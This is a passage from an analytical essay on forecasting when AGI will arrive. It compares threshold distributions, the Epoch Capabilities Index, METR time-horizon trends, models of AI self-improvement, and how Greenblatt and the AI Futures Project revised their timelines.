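| Uniform from 0 to 300 points | 0.047 | 47% | 88% |

With an exponential distribution, the chance per point is always 1/150, because passing 140 points without AGI leaves the distribution of the remaining gap unchanged. The long-tailed distribution has the baseline's shape, with a probability of 150/(150 + g) that the gap exceeds g. Its chance per point falls from 1/150 to 1/290 over the decade, because a threshold not reached in the first 140 points is probably far away. The uniform distribution has an end-point, so its chance per point rises from 1/300 to 1/160 as the remaining range shrinks.

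A capability measure therefore doesn't guarantee that progress will raise the forecast. If a new model gains five points overnight and isn't AGI, the chance of AGI in the next ten years stays the same under the exponential distribution, rises from 46.7% to 47.5% under the uniform one, and falls from 48.3% to 47.5% under the long-tailed one. With a long-tailed distribution, a gain in capability that falls short of AGI counts as one more failure, like a year without AGI in the baseline.

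Progress can raise the forecast in two ways. If the threshold distribution is concentrated around some level above x, each gain brings x closer to that level. A gain may also be a reason to expect faster progress from now on, which raises the hazard under all three distributions because the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as the scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index and fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

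1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, the expected score rises from 25% for a model at 140 to 72% for a model at 150. On WeirdML, with a shallow slope, it rises only from 39% to 59%.

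Fitting every model's capability and every test's difficulty and slope together puts the models on one scale, even if they were never given the same tests. The fit uses only the scores, not release dates or amounts of computation. It doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 174. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, so the best score has risen 48 points since then. A gap of 50 points is therefore roughly one more advance as large as the one from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2, a gap of 150 is about three, and a gap of 500 is about ten. Exponential distributions with those means give the following chances of AGI within ten years.

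| Mean gap | Hazard rate at 14 points a year | Ten-year chance at 14 points a year | Ten-year chance at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.28 | 94% | 70% |
| 150 points | 0.093 | 61% | 33% |
| 500 points | 0.028 | 24% | 11% |

The last column uses the slower pace that Epoch AI found for models that don't reason at length before answering.

Even the lowest figure in the table is about four times the baseline's 2.6%. To get 2.6% at the current pace, the mean gap would have to be about 5,200 points, more than a hundred times the distance from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2. A gap that large sounds absurd, but the index doesn't refute the baseline, because the index measures only the speed of progress. The high figures come from the forecaster's assumption that AGI is somewhere on this scale, at a distance comparable to the distances AI has already covered.

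A forecaster who can't choose among the three mean gaps might weight them equally, which gives a 60% chance of AGI within ten years. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, most of the weight will have moved to the 500-point gap, and the chance for the following decade will be 40%. A mixture of exponentials has a long tail, so uncertainty about the mean restores the usual pattern in which failure lowers the forecast.

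The same forecaster has to decide whether the points AI has already passed count as failures, which is the choice of start-time again in different units. If the chance per point had been the same ever since GPT-4, the probability of passing the first 48 points without AGI would be 38% for a mean gap of 50 points and 91% for a mean gap of 500. Updating on this lowers the ten-year chance from 60% to 51%. But few people in 2023 thought that a model slightly better than GPT-4 might be AGI, and a forecaster who also finds that implausible should give those early points less weight.

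Nobody knows what index value would mean AGI, or whether any value would. Ho and colleagues write that it is unclear what a given capability score means, and Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number". One can convert an index value into expected benchmark scores, but these become less informative as models improve. By the formula, models at 174 and 300 should both score above 99% on ARC-AGI. Interpreting a score of 300 would require much harder tests, some of which may not exist yet.

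The index also leaves out things that AGI requires by definition. AGI has to cost no more than a human, but the index doesn't measure price or speed. AGI also has to manage virtually every cognitive task, and a model can score well overall while being weak at some of them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. They also note that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only some economically useful tasks.

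Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for an employee. This result makes it harder to believe that the threshold is only a few points away, but it is consistent with a gap of 50 points or 500. It is also consistent with some missing ability holding AI back while the index keeps rising.

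Another difficulty is that a gap can be exponential on one scale but not on another. Index scores closely follow the logarithm of the length of tasks that models can complete, so each additional point multiplies task length by a fixed factor. A gap that is exponential in points is therefore long-tailed in task length. The threshold formula gives the same forecast on either scale if the forecaster converts F correctly. But people tend to pick a simple distribution on whichever scale they are using, so two people with the same evidence will disagree if one picks an exponential in points and the other picks an exponential in hours.

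### Uneven progress

Capability rises unevenly. Of the thirteen record scores set between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI's o1 raised the record by 6 points and its GPT-5 Pro by only 0.3. For November 12, 2026, Epoch AI's trend predicted a record of 168.0, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2's 174 was just inside the range.

If the path is uneven, AGI arrives when x first reaches the threshold, a moment mathematicians call the first-passage time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the arrival of AGI this way and specifies the threshold separately from the process that moves capability towards it. The two assumptions can then vary independently, so a forecaster can think the threshold is close but progress is slow, or that it is far away but progress is fast.

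The simplest random version adds a continuous random walk to the straight line:

x(t) = x₀ + v × t + σ × W(t).

Here v is the average speed, W is Brownian motion and σ is the typical size of the random part after one year. If the gap is a known number of points, a, the first-passage time has an inverse Gaussian distribution with mean a/v and standard deviation σ × √a / v^(3/2). The scatter of the thirteen records around a rise of 14 points a year suggests a σ of about 4, some of which is measurement error.

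If the gap were known to be 50 points, AGI would take 3.6 years on average, with a 90% range from about 2.8 to 4.5 years. The hazard would be close to zero for the first two years and then climb steeply. If the gap were known to be 150 points, the mean would be 10.7 years and the standard deviation less than one year. If the gap is instead unknown and has an exponential distribution with a mean of 150 points, the standard deviation is 10.7 years even when progress is perfectly steady. Adding the random walk to that example leaves the chance of AGI within ten years at 61%. Variation in progress from one model release to the next therefore hardly matters for a ten-year forecast, because it mostly averages out.

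Errors in the average speed don't average out. With the same 150-point mean gap, the ten-year chance is 33% at 6 points a year and 77% at 22. If the speed starts at 14 points a year and grows by 15% annually instead of staying constant, the chance rises from 61% to 87%. For the 500-point gap, it rises from 24% to 46%.

Epoch AI found that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were emerging. A forecaster who had extrapolated a straight line just before then would have underestimated progress for the next two years. Fable 5.2 might be the start of another acceleration. A straight line from the first record of September 2024 to its score of 174 rises by 17 points a year, which would raise the 61% figure to 68%. But Bogaart and colleagues point out that the score is "just one data point".

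Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method could detect an acceleration. They simulated benchmark results for models whose progress suddenly doubled in speed, fitted the index to them, and checked whether the best-fitting line bent sharply enough to raise an alarm. With moderate noise, the alarm came within two to three months. When they simulated progress with no acceleration, the method raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions, so a forecaster who doubled v at every alarm would often be responding to noise. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence.

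### If AI speeds up its own improvement

The most consequential kind of acceleration would come from AI systems doing the research that improves them. A simple equation for this is

dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε),

where A is the quality of AI software. If ε is zero, A grows exponentially. If ε is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite on a definite date. Curves like this have a poor record with dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to two thousand years of world population, and it became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026.

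Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, replaced the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies A by some factor, and the average wait for the next one is proportional to A^(−ε). They proved that this randomness doesn't affect whether A becomes infinite, which always happens if ε is positive and never happens otherwise. It does turn the single date into a distribution, which they calculated exactly.

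For illustration, they set ε to 0.39 and the initial pace to one doubling every 4.5 months. With these values, the smooth curve becomes infinite after 16.7 months. The table gives the results for improvements of different sizes, with all times in months. Its last two columns concern a test for acceleration.

| Effect of each improvement on A | Mean time until A is infinite | 90% range | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Mean time left at detection |
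|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| Rises by 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Doubles | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Rises tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

The date is fairly predictable when progress consists of many small improvements, because long and short waits cancel out. If each improvement instead doubles A, the expected waits are 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 months and so on. The first few make up most of the total, so a single long wait among them can substantially delay the date.

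These are not dates for AGI, because A would cross any finite threshold before becoming infinite, and because the equation assumes that AI has already taken over AI research, which may itself require something close to AGI. Li and colleagues describe their figures as illustrations, not forecasts. They also show that a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents A from ever becoming infinite. This matters less for AGI, because growth with a delay is still faster than exponential and A would still cross any finite threshold.

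Their result about the remaining time is more useful to a forecaster. Even if ε and the size of the improvements are known exactly, the remaining time always has the same distribution when measured in units of the current expected wait for the next improvement. With improvements that double A, the mean is 4.2 waits and the 90% range is 2.1 to 7.1, both at the beginning and just before the end. The uncertainty shrinks in months but not as a share of the time left. To have a 95% chance of finishing preparations that take a year, people would have to start while the expected wait was still at least 5.6 months, which is longer than the 4.5 months at which the example begins.

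If ε is itself uncertain and could be very close to zero, the chance of still waiting after a long time t falls only in proportion to 1/t. Li and colleagues show this with a prior that gives a 74% probability that the feedback is strong enough for A to become infinite. If it is, the median time in the smooth model is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten, and the mean is infinite. This model of explosive growth therefore has the same kind of tail as the baseline constant-hazard prior, in which the probability of no AGI after t years is 299/(299 + t). Both have this tail because the forecaster can't rule out a rate arbitrarily close to zero.

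The test in the table compares steady exponential growth with acceleration, and allows a 5% chance of error in either direction. It assumes ideal conditions, in which the observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how much faster improvements would come if growth were accelerating. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate by ℓ, the test needs about 3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3) improvements when ℓ is small. It detects acceleration made of 1% improvements while most of the time is still left. If each improvement doubles A, the test needs nine of them, and by then, on average, 90% of the time has passed.

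Someone who watches the index sees much less than this ideal observer. They get about one record every seven or eight weeks, each with an error of several points, and they don't know ℓ. Li and colleagues prove that without a lower limit on ℓ, no fixed number of observations can guarantee a useful error rate, because a slight enough acceleration is indistinguishable from steady growth.

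## Estimates of the remaining distance and how they are revised

If AGI arrives when capability crosses an unknown threshold, a forecast depends on both how far away that threshold is and how fast AI is improving. New evidence often bears on both. A model that passes a hard exam and then fails at ordinary office work has gained ability, but its failure also shows that AGI requires something the exam didn't measure. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* describes how people learn more about what human-level AI involves as AI systems master image recognition, essay writing and the bar exam, so the threshold appears to move away almost as quickly as AI approaches it. Its example is self-driving cars, which improved rapidly while their full arrival kept being delayed.

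Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is 50 points above today's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score rises by 14 points a year. The forecaster would then expect AGI in about 3.6 years. A year later, the best score has risen by 14 points, but the forecaster has concluded from AI's failures that the threshold is 20 points higher than first estimated. The gap is now 56 points, or four years, so the expected date is 1.4 years later than before, despite a year of normal progress.

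If a forecaster's estimate of the threshold has risen after several advances and will predictably rise again after the next, it is already too low, and the forecaster should raise it now. After that, new evidence should, on average, lower the estimate as much as it raises it.

### Ruling out the next few years

The simplest way to use evidence that something is missing is to rule out AGI in the near future. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6% when he assumed in advance that it would not arrive by the end of 2025. This implies that about 3.6 of the 8.0 percentage points had been assigned to 2021–2025. Removing them leaves 4.4 points, which become 4.6% when the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

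In the baseline, ruling out the next k years leaves a chance of (10 − k)/379 that AGI arrives by the end of 2036.

| Years ruled out | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Chance in the ten years after the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 2.64% |
| 2027–2028 | 2.11% | 2.62% |
| 2027–2029 | 1.85% | 2.62% |
| 2027–2031 | 1.32% | 2.60% |

These changes are small because the baseline assigned only a 0.8% chance to AGI arriving in 2027–2029. Ruling out those years has a larger effect on a forecast that assigns a higher chance to AGI arriving soon. If the remaining gap is exponentially distributed with a mean of 150 points and progress is 14 points a year, ruling out the same three years lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 61% to 48%.

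The correction gives no information about what happens after the excluded years. Someone who rules out 2027–2029 because AI systems lack a particular ability probably expects the yearly chance of AGI to rise as systems acquire it. The baseline's yearly chance instead falls slightly, from 1/370 to 1/373. To improve on this, the forecaster needs an estimate of how far AI is from AGI.

### Hanson's share of the way

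The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, tried to get that estimate by asking experts. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that over twenty years the areas of AI he knew best had come 5–10% of the way from where they started to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. Other AI veterans at a conference he attended roughly agreed. He asked experts in other subfields the same question until 2017.

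If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, it needs another 20/f − 20 years. The last column below shows the result for some of the answers.

| Expert and year | Subfield | Share of the way in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
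| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later calculated a median of 372 years from 2020 for his respondents, assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

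Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight one can always define areas where AI has made great progress. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records further reasons for his long timelines. He thought the current boom looked like earlier ones. He also argued that if progress isn't especially lumpy and nobody knows how close AGI is, there is good reason to doubt it is only five years away. He distrusted researchers' forecasts of around fifty years because rewording the question changes the answers.

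A larger survey in 2016 asked machine learning researchers a similar question, and the same extrapolation gave only 36 years from 2020. Respondents' experience explains part of the difference. Answers from the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their field implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten implied 24. AI Impacts suggests that most progress may have been recent, so newcomers saw only the fast part, or that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen. Two-thirds of the respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating.

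Later progress contradicted several of Hanson's answers, most clearly those about language. At Kautz's pace, language processing would now be 15% of the way to human level. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 27% of the sentences as true and 8% as describing something important. Language models have since won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in November 2026 one of them helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz recounted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Progress in language doesn't refute Dollar's answer about robotic grasping, but grasping matters less for AGI, which concerns cognitive tasks.

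Even if the experts judged past progress correctly, the date extrapolated from their estimates may be wrong, because it depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. A field that has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years needs 380 more years at that pace, but only 29 if its pace doubles every five years from then on. It is also odd to project a constant pace for centuries when the inputs behind it were growing. If research effort kept growing at 11% a year for 372 years, it would multiply by nearly 10¹⁷, and it is hard to believe AGI requires that much.

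### METR's time horizon

Experts who disagree about whether AI is "five per cent of the way" to AGI can't settle the matter by measurement, because the phrase has no unit. METR uses the time a task takes a person as its unit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

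P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/H)ᵇ),

where t is the time the task takes a person, b controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and H is the time horizon. When t = H the formula gives 50%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and models usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

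METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-scored recent models on a larger set of tasks. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet an hour, GPT-5 3.6 hours and Claude Opus 4.5 5.3 hours. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR updated its estimates in November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a horizon of about one working week and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

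The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those figures could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. In the January task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

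Increasing task length by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

### From a trend to a date

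If the horizon is H today, doubles every d months and has to reach H*, the wait is d × log₂(H*/H) months. The table starts from a 40-hour working week. In its last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a simple version of what forecasters call superexponential growth.

| Horizon required | Doublings | 3.6 months per doubling | 196 days per doubling | 3.6 months at first, then 10% shorter each time |
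|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.1 | 7 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| One working year | 5.6 | 20 months | 36 months | 16 months |
| Ten working years | 9.0 | 32 months | 58 months | 22 months |
| A hundred working years | 12.3 | 44 months | 79 months | 26 months |

If the estimate of today's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the 3.6-month forecasts change by only about four months. The choice of target matters much more, and it cannot be inferred from the trend. In the last column, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, so every target, however long, is reached within three years.

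The trend on METR's tasks may also differ from the trend in actual work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80%-success horizons projected from METR's results with company data on real research tasks. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 amounts to five doublings, so it would delay the dates by only 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. If that continues, the forecaster needs a longer doubling time, and the delay grows with the distance to the target.

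### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt, a forecaster at Redwood Research, lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15% after GPT-5. At the start of 2025, he had thought that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August. They fell far short, so he had to choose a new doubling time for the horizon. METR's results for 2025 implied 135 days, but he thought a single jump with OpenAI's o3 might explain the fast pace, and he settled on 170 days.

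He then asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month, which is when he expected automation to start speeding up AI research substantially. At 170 days per doubling, AI would reach this point in four years, in 2029. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require doublings every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. He allowed roughly two more years for AI to take over all research engineering, and another three to 18 months for the rest of AI research. Adding the middle of each range puts full automation of AI research around 2032, roughly in line with the 45% chance he gave it by the start of 2033, down from 50%.

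So the new data changed one input, the speed, and he used his judgment to decide by how much. He also set the lengths of the later stages by judgment. His doubling time has since turned out to be too long. It implies a horizon of about 16 hours by November 2026, or 24 if one starts from GPT-5's re-scored 3.6 hours, but GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours.

His 2026 revision also changed his estimate of the remaining distance. On programming tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, Redwood Research put the horizon at around 20 times METR's figure, and he had expected about four times. The difference equals 2.3 doublings, or 13 months at the pace he had previously assumed. Learning that AI was further along than he had thought, and useful at a lower level of capability, also led him to expect faster progress that year. The correction doesn't apply to all research, because he estimated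 the horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies at only a half or a third of METR's.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its timelines on a simulation of AI research. The earliest milestone it forecasts is the automated coder, an AI system good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original simulation used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

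AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, three months after the group had published the simulation. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. In between, METR had released new scores, which lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In a plain exponential forecast, that change alone shortens the wait by a fifth, which accounts for about ten of the roughly 17 months in Kokotajlo's revision. METR's higher scores for recent models account for at most three more. The rest must come from other inputs, such as newer models or the horizon required, or from judgment.

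Much of the change in the doubling time came from re-scoring existing models. METR lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. Forecasts that depend on the trend moved to earlier dates, although the models hadn't changed.

By August the AI Futures Project had become dissatisfied with the time horizon, writing that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In the simplest version of the uplift forecast, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from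 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The estimated date still depends on a disputed measurement of today's uplift. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, from a METR study, and starting from that figure would delay the date to 2030. Anthropic employees reported an uplift of 4. All three measures produced similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views.

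The group also checks its dates against *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff from coding automation to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to 75%. This method revises the scenario's speed but not its sequence of events.

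The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at twice its historical pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's own contribution multiplied the pace by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, the group's most aggressive, the chance of a contribution that large by then had been less than 4%. In August he had estimated a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could replace a company's entire human research staff, would arrive before 2029. After the November revision, everyone in the group expected one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

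They reached that estimate partly by extrapolating simple trends, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid 2028, and partly by filtering the simulation. They kept its original range of inputs and discarded every simulated history that didn't match the factor of 1.7. The median date in the remaining histories was February 2027. When they also required a contribution of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because most histories that reached 1.7 in November had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over that period.

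### Refitting, judgment and the outside view

The filtered simulation comes closest of these revisions to Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior over the inputs and weights each simulated history by a likelihood of one if it matches the observation and zero if it doesn't. This treats METR's estimate as exact, but METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. METR also noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

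Suppose the simulation gave a 4% chance to a true contribution of 1.7 and 96% to one of 1.2, and that METR's findings were five times as probable under 1.7. Accounting for the uncertainty gives 1.7 a posterior weight of only 17%, whereas the filter gives it 100%. A result so unlikely under the simulation is also evidence that the simulation is wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the miss but reached no strong conclusion, so the filtered date relies on a model they already doubt.

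The April revision mixed new measurements with judgment, and Greenblatt's revisions were judgments supported by explicit arithmetic. Davidson, whose 2021 priors excluded evidence of this kind, has also relied on judgment. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards shorter timelines, revising both distance and speed, because AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. He was less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress would keep accelerating after AI takes over the research, since a shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow it.

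The AI Futures forecasters also adjust their simulation's output by hand. Brendan Halstead lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. Lifland lengthens his forecasts to allow for unknown errors. When an earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, he moved his own median to 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. The group's remaining disagreements are partly intuitive. In an account of the AI Futures Project's views, one member called the biggest difference outside the explicit inputs "a pure vibes-level difference".

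Those corrections are a limited kind of outside view, since they draw on how often models of AI progress have been wrong. Greenblatt did something similar when he chose a doubling time between the recent 135 days and the historical 210 days. But unlike the baseline, none of these forecasts starts from the record of other ambitious technologies or counts the years since 1956 as failures.

In November the AI Futures forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, while the baseline gives AGI a 1 in 370 chance of arriving in 2027. Someone who starts from the baseline would need evidence with a Bayes factor between about 200 and 690 to reach the forecasters' figures, and would have to justify that factor separately from the trend lines.

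## Conditioning on intermediate milestones

A forecaster can divide AGI into parts and condition on which ones AI systems have completed, instead of extrapolating one continuous trend. The size of the update depends on how many parts remain and on whether completing one quickly suggests that the others are easy too.

### AGI as several goals

Davidson tried this within his own framework. Many definitions of AGI list several requirements. For example, software must be able to drive, teach and give business advice, or it must see, use language and plan. In his conjunctive model, AGI requires achieving several goals that researchers pursue at the same time. Each goal has its own unknown yearly chance of success, and AGI arrives when researchers have achieved them all.

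With one virtual success and β virtual failures, the chance of reaching a given goal within n years is n/(β + n). The goals are independent, so the chance of reaching two of them is the square of this. In continuous time, the hazard rate for AGI with two goals is

h(n) = 2n / ((β + n)(β + 2n)).

The hazard for completing both goals starts at zero, because nobody completes two separate goals at once. It rises until n = β/√2 and then slowly falls. Davidson gives each goal a first-trial probability of 1/100, so β is 99 and the hazard peaks after 70 years, at the end of 2026. It is below the baseline's hazard for the first 33 years, but at its peak it is 0.35% a year, compared with the baseline's 0.27%.

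He chose 1/100 because it keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at about 25%, the same as for a single goal with a first-trial probability of 1/300. He reasons that the ambitious technologies used to estimate the 1/300 figure probably also needed several things to work, so the figure already accounts for the difficulty of combining them. The table uses the same rule for different numbers of goals.

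| Goals | First-trial probability of each | Davidson's forecast for 2036, made at the end of 2020 | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 1/100 | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| 100 | about 2/5 | 6.9% | 4.5% |

Adding goals raises the forecast slightly, because it moves probability from the early decades to later ones without changing the total for the century.

In the sequential model, researchers must complete the steps in order, at most one a year. Davidson found no simple formula, so he ran simulations. The yearly chance of AGI stays low for longer than in the conjunctive model and then rises further. With ten steps, it takes about fifty years to exceed the yearly chance in the single-goal model, and after that the two stay within roughly a factor of two.

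The forecasts change so little because both models condition only on something being unfinished. In the two-goal case, after seventy years without AGI, there is a 59% chance that only one goal is still open and a 41% chance that both are. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is 5.6% if one is open and 0.3% if both are. The 3.4% in the table is the weighted average of these two very different forecasts. With evidence about which goals researchers have reached, we could tell which of the two to use.

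The result also depends on fixing the probability for the first hundred years. If someone instead fixed it for the first five hundred, started from a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and assumed a hundred independent goals, AGI within a century would be almost impossible. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in this view, but he gives it some weight as part of the 10% he assigns to AGI being impossible.

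### Knowing how many parts remain

An appendix to Davidson's study considers a forecaster who knows how many goals are still open after 64 years. Each goal gets Laplace's prior, with a 50% chance of success in the first year.

| Goals still open at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

The chance of meeting three goals is the chance of meeting one, cubed. With all three still unmet, the 2036 forecast falls below 1%, even though the prior for each goal is far more optimistic than the baseline.

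If the goals are treated as independent, the number already reached doesn't affect the forecast. Davidson points out that it would still be 0.8% if AGI had required a thousand goals and researchers had reached 997 of them, because a forecaster couldn't infer from those successes that the last three are probably manageable. Suppose instead that all thousand goals had the same yearly chance of success. That chance would have to be about 9% for researchers to have reached 997 in 64 years, and the chance of reaching the last three by 2036 would be 45%. The last three are presumably harder than average, so 45% is too high, but the 0.8% forecast leaves out nearly all of the evidence.

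The estimate also depends on how long people have been working on the open goals. Davidson suggests, without modelling it, that researchers might have been attempting them for only about five years. With five failures each instead of 64, the chance of reaching three open goals by 2036 is 38%.

Suppose researchers complete steps in order at a known rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. The number of steps they complete in ten years then has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, and AGI arrives within that time if they complete at least as many steps as remained at the start.

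| Steps remaining | Chance of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|
| 4 | 14% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 1 | 86% |

A forecaster who thought all four cases equally likely would give AGI a 48% chance, so learning the true number of remaining steps could move the forecast a long way in either direction. All of these figures are far above the baseline's because assuming a known rate of one step every five years is optimistic. Since the rate is known, a year without a completed step leaves the forecast for the next ten years unchanged, and completing a step raises it only because fewer steps remain. In reality, people would doubt the rate if a step took thirty years instead of five.

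### Milestones that share AGI's difficulty

The baseline can be put in continuous time so that one achievement affects the estimated difficulty of the rest. Suppose AGI arrives at an unknown yearly rate λ, with a prior proportional to e^(−299λ), and a milestone arrives at ten times that rate, 10λ. Both will come early if AI is an easy field and late if it is a hard one.

Suppose researchers reach the milestone in year s, and AGI is still absent after 70 years. The milestone contributes a likelihood proportional to λe^(−10sλ) and AGI's absence contributes e^(−70λ), so the posterior is proportional to

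λ × e^(−(369 + 10s)λ).

The extra λ at the front has the same effect as adding one success to the record. The 10s in the exponent has the effect of adding 10s failures, because each year of waiting for such a fast milestone counts as much as ten years of waiting for AGI. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is

1 − ((369 + 10s)/(379 + 10s))².

| Milestone reached | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
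|---|---|
| Year 10 (1966) | 4.1% |
| Year 37 (1993) | 2.65% |
| Year 60 (2016) | 2.0% |
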